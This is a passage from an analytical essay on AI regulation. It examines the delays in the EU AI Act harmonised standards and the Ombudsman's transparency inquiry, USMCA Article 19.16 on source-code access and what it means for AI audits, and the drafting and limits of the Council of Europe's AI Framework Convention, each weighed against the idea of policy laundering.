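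The Commission also has controls closer to the drafting. Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings, and seven were registered as observers in early 2026. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission is also assessing the finished texts itself, a job it usually gives to outside consultants. It says its officials explain the law and do not draft the standards. Two committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had given input on drafts that did not fit the Act, though the researchers could not verify this.

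The most drastic step came in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts and decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry on such a standard would have to wait for its next version. National bodies in Europe and the United States expressed concern.

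Hennessy and Mügge call the measures unprecedented and say they would amount to exceptional interference if the Commission had pressed for them. The Commission has since confirmed that it urged the two bodies to deal with the delays, but not that it asked for these particular steps. The researchers also warn that such intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standards. Campaigners who want the Commission to protect the Act from industry face an awkward choice, because a shortened procedure takes away their chance to change the text too.

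### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, require consultants to name their clients, and make the committee's minutes public.

The Commission replied that it did not hold the affiliations. It also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal. The Court of Justice had ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, but the Commission argued that the ruling did not cover drafts and minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. Under this distinction, the public can read a standard once it has legal force but cannot find out who argued for what while the text could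 still change.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public should have access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She also encouraged the Commission to use its powers to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several non-binding suggestions.

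The rules for setting standards may change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal is meant to make standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more of a say.

### Late standards and the postponed duties

The Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and its duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

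A private committee's missed deadlines helped persuade legislators to postpone a law they had already passed. The preamble to the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, gives as one reason "the delayed preparation of standards" that companies would need in order to comply. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) also cites a delay in setting up the national authorities and assessment arrangements.

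Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 to keep the work at ISO, but they offered no direct evidence. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work by more than a year, but it concerned quality management, the first standard to be finished, so it cannot alone explain why the others are even later. JTC 21 also had an unusually hard task, because nobody had used harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights before.

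### Delegation or laundering

Writing these standards resembles policy laundering in some respects. People disagree about how demanding the Act's duties should be, and companies that would prefer lighter ones help write the international texts. Public-interest groups have difficulty getting into SC 42, as they did with ICAO's passport meetings, although JTC 21 is considerably more open. A standard that passes through both committees can return to the EU with legal force.

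But elected legislators chose this arrangement publicly, when the European Parliament and the member states wrote a role for harmonised standards into the Act and voted for it. This is delegation, in which a legislature openly gives a task to someone else and keeps some means of correcting the result. The Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard after its citation, although the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also write its own specifications if the standards prove inadequate.

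The actors also differ, because Hosein's governments both promoted a policy and brought it home, whereas in the ISO/IEC 42001 dispute companies promoted the international text and the Commission refused it. A company cannot complete the last step without the Commission's help. There is little sign that anybody exaggerated an obligation. ISO and IEC had designed a general management standard for organisations everywhere, and neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor Hennessy and Mügge quote anyone who told European legislators that WTO rules or the Vienna Agreement required them to accept it. Such a claim would have been wrong, since both contain exceptions.

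Legislators can delegate too much even when they do so openly. Gornet and Maxwell argue that technical standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because whether someone has violated a right depends on the circumstances and is for a judge to decide. A standard can set out how a company should test its hiring software for bias. But if legislators also leave JTC 21 to decide how much bias the law should tolerate, they are delegating a political question as well as technical detail.

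Hennessy and Mügge note, drawing on earlier research, that policymakers may like standards bodies because they settle sensitive issues away from public scrutiny. A government that delegated for that reason would be doing something close to the policy laundering Hosein described, even if it delegated openly. There is no evidence that this was the motive behind the AI Act, which followed the EU's usual method for regulating products.

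## Trade agreements and the Council of Europe's AI treaty

A ratified treaty can restrict laws that nobody has proposed yet. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, has a source-code clause that critics see as a limit on AI regulation. Critics of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, have the opposite complaint, that it requires very little of governments.

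### What Article 19.16 forbids

The source-code clause is Article 19.16 of the USMCA, which Global Affairs Canada publishes under its Canadian name, the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. The clause bars a government from demanding the source code of software, or access to it, "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of that software in its territory. The ban also covers any algorithm expressed in the code. It protects only software that belongs to a person or company from another USMCA country.

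Under an exception in the article, a regulator or court may order the owner to preserve the code and make it available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), a trade association's guide for compliance staff, notes that the digital trade chapter also excludes government procurement. A public agency can therefore insist on seeing the code of software it buys for its own use.

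The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the Obama administration negotiated, had a narrower clause. It covered only mass-market software and did not mention algorithms.

### A worked example: auditing hiring software

Suppose a US state bans the sale of hiring software that has not been audited for bias, and a Canadian company wants to sell its hiring software there. Whether the law breaches Article 19.16 depends mostly on what the auditor has to see.

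Many audits need only the program's results. If a hiring program shortlists 40 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the women's selection rate is 60 per cent of the men's, and an auditor can calculate this without reading any code. New York City already requires employers to commission audits of roughly this kind. Article 19.16 does not restrict demands for test results, so a state law requiring similar audits would probably not violate it.

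The dispute is about a stricter law, under which a state agency inspects the code of every program before it goes on sale. Critics rely on the words "as a condition for" sale, which describe such a law exactly. They also rely on the word "specific" in the exception, since a routine check of every product is hard to call a specific investigation. Defenders can point to the words "inspection" and "examination", which don't imply that anyone suspects wrongdoing, and an agency that studies one named program is arguably carrying out a specific examination. The critics have the better reading, because the exception would cancel most of the rule if a compulsory inspection of everything counted as specific.

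A state that required companies to show their code to private auditors would be in an even weaker position, because the exception covers only access by regulators and courts.

The clause does not protect an American company selling in its own country. But the state would have to either exempt Canadian and Mexican sellers, which would be unfair to local ones, or drop the demand for everyone. An American company might also try to qualify by transferring ownership of its software to a Canadian subsidiary.

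The Canadian company could not enforce the article itself, but its government could ask for a dispute panel. If the panel found a breach and the United States did nothing about it, Canada could withdraw trade benefits. A panel cannot strike down a state law. Under the act that implements the USMCA, only the federal government can sue in American courts to invalidate a state law for breaching the agreement.

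That last power could matter because the current federal government dislikes state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that threatens them with lawsuits from a Justice Department task force. A source-code clause would give the department another argument, but only against a law that required Canadian or Mexican owners to hand over their code.

No government appears to have challenged an AI law under Article 19.16. ICPA had found no completed panel report on any part of the digital trade chapter by 18 October 2026. Governments can also get another country to change its law without a panel. Canada repealed its tax on large digital companies after American pressure in trade talks, and no panel ever ruled on whether the tax broke the agreement.

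### The argument about international preemption

In American law, preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws. In March 2023, Daniel Rangel and Lori Wallach of Rethink Trade used the phrase "international preemption" for trade rules that override both federal and state laws. Their group campaigns against such rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky, both Democrats, took up the argument in a letter of 22 July 2026 to the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026). Quoting Rangel and Wallach, they warned that the industry's strategy would "lock the United States and other countries into binding international rules".

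Their main objection is that a regulator that can see code only in a specific case may have to wait until a system has harmed somebody. They want governments to be able to screen systems in advance. They asked Greer to remove the source-code provisions from any revised agreement and to say whether officials had discussed them with technology companies. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, had told the government in its own submission that the agreement's digital rules "must be reworked".

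Warren and Schakowsky go too far when they write that the protections make it "virtually impossible" for regulators to hold large technology companies to account for AI. Even the EU's AI Act, which is stricter on high-risk systems than any American law, gives authorities access to source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Such a request would fit fairly comfortably within the USMCA's exception.

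Defenders of source-code clauses usually argue that some governments demand technology as a condition of entering their market and may pass it to local competitors. BSA, a software industry group, made this case in the current review when it asked to keep the agreement's ban on forced technology transfer. The worry is reasonable, but a rule against handing code to competitors would not need to restrict a safety regulator that keeps the code confidential.

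In *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Barfield (2024) argued instead that the USMCA has a public policy exception that gives governments "full authority to intervene" if its rules ever conflict with AI policy. He also said that nobody in the debates about AI regulation had raised an alarm about the agreement, and that the Biden administration did not fear a challenge under it when writing its executive order on AI.

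The exception Barfield describes is in Article 19.11, which concerns cross-border data transfers, and Article 19.16 has no equivalent. A government defending a source-code demand would have to use the exception for specific investigations or the agreement's general exceptions, which cover matters such as measures necessary to protect public morals. Barfield is also wrong that nobody had raised an alarm. Rethink Trade published a paper on exactly this subject in July 2023, a year before he wrote. His point about the executive order is better, but the order was not a hard test because it did not make companies disclose source code.

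### The American reversal at the WTO

In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for rules on source code and data flows that it had promoted for years in the World Trade Organization's talks on electronic commerce. Barfield writes that the government pulled out of the talks, but he also reports that it declined to endorse a draft in the summer of 2024, so it was evidently still taking part.

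Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, said the country needed "policy space" while technology and the economy were changing, and later mentioned AI in particular. Barfield calls this a ruse to please the left of the Democratic Party. Whatever her motive, the decision had the opposite effect of policy laundering, because it stopped an international rule from settling a question that Congress was still debating. The decision did not change the USMCA.

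### What industry wants from the 2026 review

The USMCA requires its members to review it, and technology companies have used the review to ask for more concessions. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* summarises submissions from nine industry groups and think tanks. Several asked for explicit permission to train AI on copyrighted material, and others asked for voluntary, industry-led standards instead of national ones. The Computer and Communications Industry Association wanted to stop governments from requesting information about model weights as a condition of market access.

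Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine most of what it does. The source code of a modern hiring model may be short and reveal little about why it rejects an applicant. Article 19.16 does not mention weights, and ICPA treats their status as unsettled. So the current clause may be a smaller obstacle to AI audits than its critics fear, but the association's proposal would be a larger one. A ban on requesting *information* about weights could also cover documents and test records that a regulator would want long before the weights themselves.

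No government is yet known to have adopted the idea. ICPA had found no formal proposal on source code or model weights by mid-October. USTR's *United States and Mexico to Convene in Mexico City* (2026) lists metals, cars, economic security, labour, agriculture and electronic payments as the topics for the July round.

The USMCA joint review is unfinished. On 1 July the United States refused to renew the agreement in its current form, but the agreement remains in force, according to Greer's statement in WTAQ's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The three countries must now review it every year, and it expires in 2036 unless they extend it. Neuffer (2026) reported in *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review* that the American government is taking comments for the next review until 12 January 2027. By 29 November the United States and Mexico had not announced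 a date for their fourth round, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* (2026).

Tariffs have received most of the recent attention. El Financiero's *Sheinbaum y Trump firmarían acuerdo provisional en cumbre del T-MEC* (2026) reported on 3 December that the American and Mexican presidents might sign an interim deal on steel and cars at the G20 summit. President Claudia Sheinbaum said the next day that the tariff talks were separate from the review and would not replace the agreement, according to Estrada's *Sheinbaum aclara que T-MEC sigue su curso* (2026).

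### Are source-code clauses policy laundering?

The existing clause does not fit the definition of policy laundering well. When negotiators wrote it in 2018, North America had hardly any AI legislation for it to block, and Congress approved the agreement by large majorities in both parties. But Congress had to accept or reject the whole agreement, so its approval is weak evidence that members supported this particular clause.

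The clause fits better on the other questions. Technology companies lobbied for the digital rules, according to a hostile but plausible account by Public Citizen, and American negotiators promoted them abroad. Negotiators kept the drafts confidential. The clause is binding, unlike the OECD and G7 principles. But neither Public Citizen nor the two Democrats name an AI bill that a legislature dropped because of the clause.

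In policy laundering, a policy's supporters usually exaggerate what international rules require, as British ministers did with passport rules. With Article 19.16, the exaggeration comes from opponents, who say that it severely restricts regulators, while its defenders say that it leaves them plenty of room. A nervous state legislator who believes the opponents might abandon an audit law that the agreement allows.

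The requests in the current review are closer to laundering. In 2025 technology companies sought a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress refused to pass. Industry groups are now asking trade negotiators to limit what governments may demand of AI developers. The two policies are different, but both would protect companies from the same state legislatures. The effort has only reached the lobbying stage, but it would meet all three parts of the definition if Greer put a ban on government requests about model weights into the agreement and the Justice Department then cited it against a state law.

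### Who wrote the Framework Convention

The Council of Europe has 46 member states. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the convention with the EU and eleven non-member states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The Cybercrime Convention had set a precedent for giving the United States a large role in one of the Council's treaties. The Council's ministers adopted the AI convention on 17 May 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign it, in September.

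Civil society groups took part as observers but lost access to the drafting, the most important stage. In January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that the committee, at the request of the United States, was moving the drafting into a group open only to potential parties to the treaty. American officials reportedly did not want to reveal their negotiating positions to people who did not represent governments.

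The restriction on the drafting group is well established, but the evidence for the American role comes mainly from Euractiv's reporting. Civil society observers could still attend the committee's plenary meetings and comment on published drafts. They had more access than the privacy groups that ICAO turned away, although they could not watch governments negotiate the wording.

### How the convention treats companies and national security

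An early draft of the convention, published in February 2023, covered both public bodies and private companies. Under the final text, governments must apply the convention only to their own use of AI and to companies acting on their behalf. They must also "address" the risks from other companies' use of AI, but can choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". They must declare which they have chosen.

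Under these rules, a city council that uses hiring software to recruit staff has to meet the convention's requirements on transparency, equality and remedies, but if a supermarket uses the same software to hire cashiers, the applicants' protection depends on which measures their government considers appropriate.

The United States, supported by several other non-EU governments, had argued for limiting the treaty to the public sector. The final compromise let the United States sign without promising to regulate private companies in the same way as public bodies. Campaigners objected that companies develop most of the AI systems the treaty is about.

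Governments also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. The convention excludes national defence entirely. When a security service in a Council of Europe country uses AI to select people for surveillance, it must therefore still comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, but it does not have to carry out the risk assessments that the AI convention requires for other uses of AI.

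The convention's enforcement is light. Governments report to a conference of the parties, and each must have some form of independent oversight at home. The convention creates no court and no right for individuals to complain to an international body. It enters into force three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

### The EU's part in the negotiations

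The European Commission negotiated for the EU under a mandate that the member states approved in November 2022, while they and the European Parliament were still arguing over the AI Act. The Commission wanted the convention to be compatible with its proposal for the Act. The negotiations could have become policy laundering in the strict sense if the Commission had secured a contested part of the Act in the convention and then told the Parliament that Europe was bound to accept it.

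The convention came too late to help the EU reach agreement on the AI Act. The European Parliament and EU member states agreed on the Act in December 2023, five months before the Council of Europe adopted the convention. The convention also requires much less of companies than the Act does, so it could not justify the Act's duties. Euractiv reported that the Commission tried to keep private companies in the convention despite American resistance. The convention also lets EU members apply EU law in their dealings with one another. The EU was mostly trying to export its rules and keep the convention from interfering with them.

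The Commission had less reason to resist the national security exemption, because the AI Act has a broad one of its own.

### A restraint and a weak requirement

The convention meets few of the tests for policy laundering. The drafting group was closed, and the American government obtained a text abroad that suited its position at home. But its position was to avoid an obligation, which a government can do without an international agreement to justify it. The treaty also expressly allows its parties to give people wider protection, so a minister who cited it as a reason to reject a stricter AI law would be misrepresenting it.

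More plausibly, a government could overstate what it has done by ratifying, presenting the treaty as proof that it regulates AI while choosing very modest measures for private companies. Its critics would then need to read its declaration on private companies, which contains a commitment they can check.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA restricts future legislators much more than the convention does. A parliament can pass a tougher law than the convention requires at any time, but the United States cannot rewrite the USMCA without Canada and Mexico, and state legislatures have no vote on it. The evidence is stronger for the convention, because anyone can compare its early draft with its final text and see what companies were spared from doing. The harm from Article 19.16 is harder to document because it would consist largely of audit laws that legislators never proposed.
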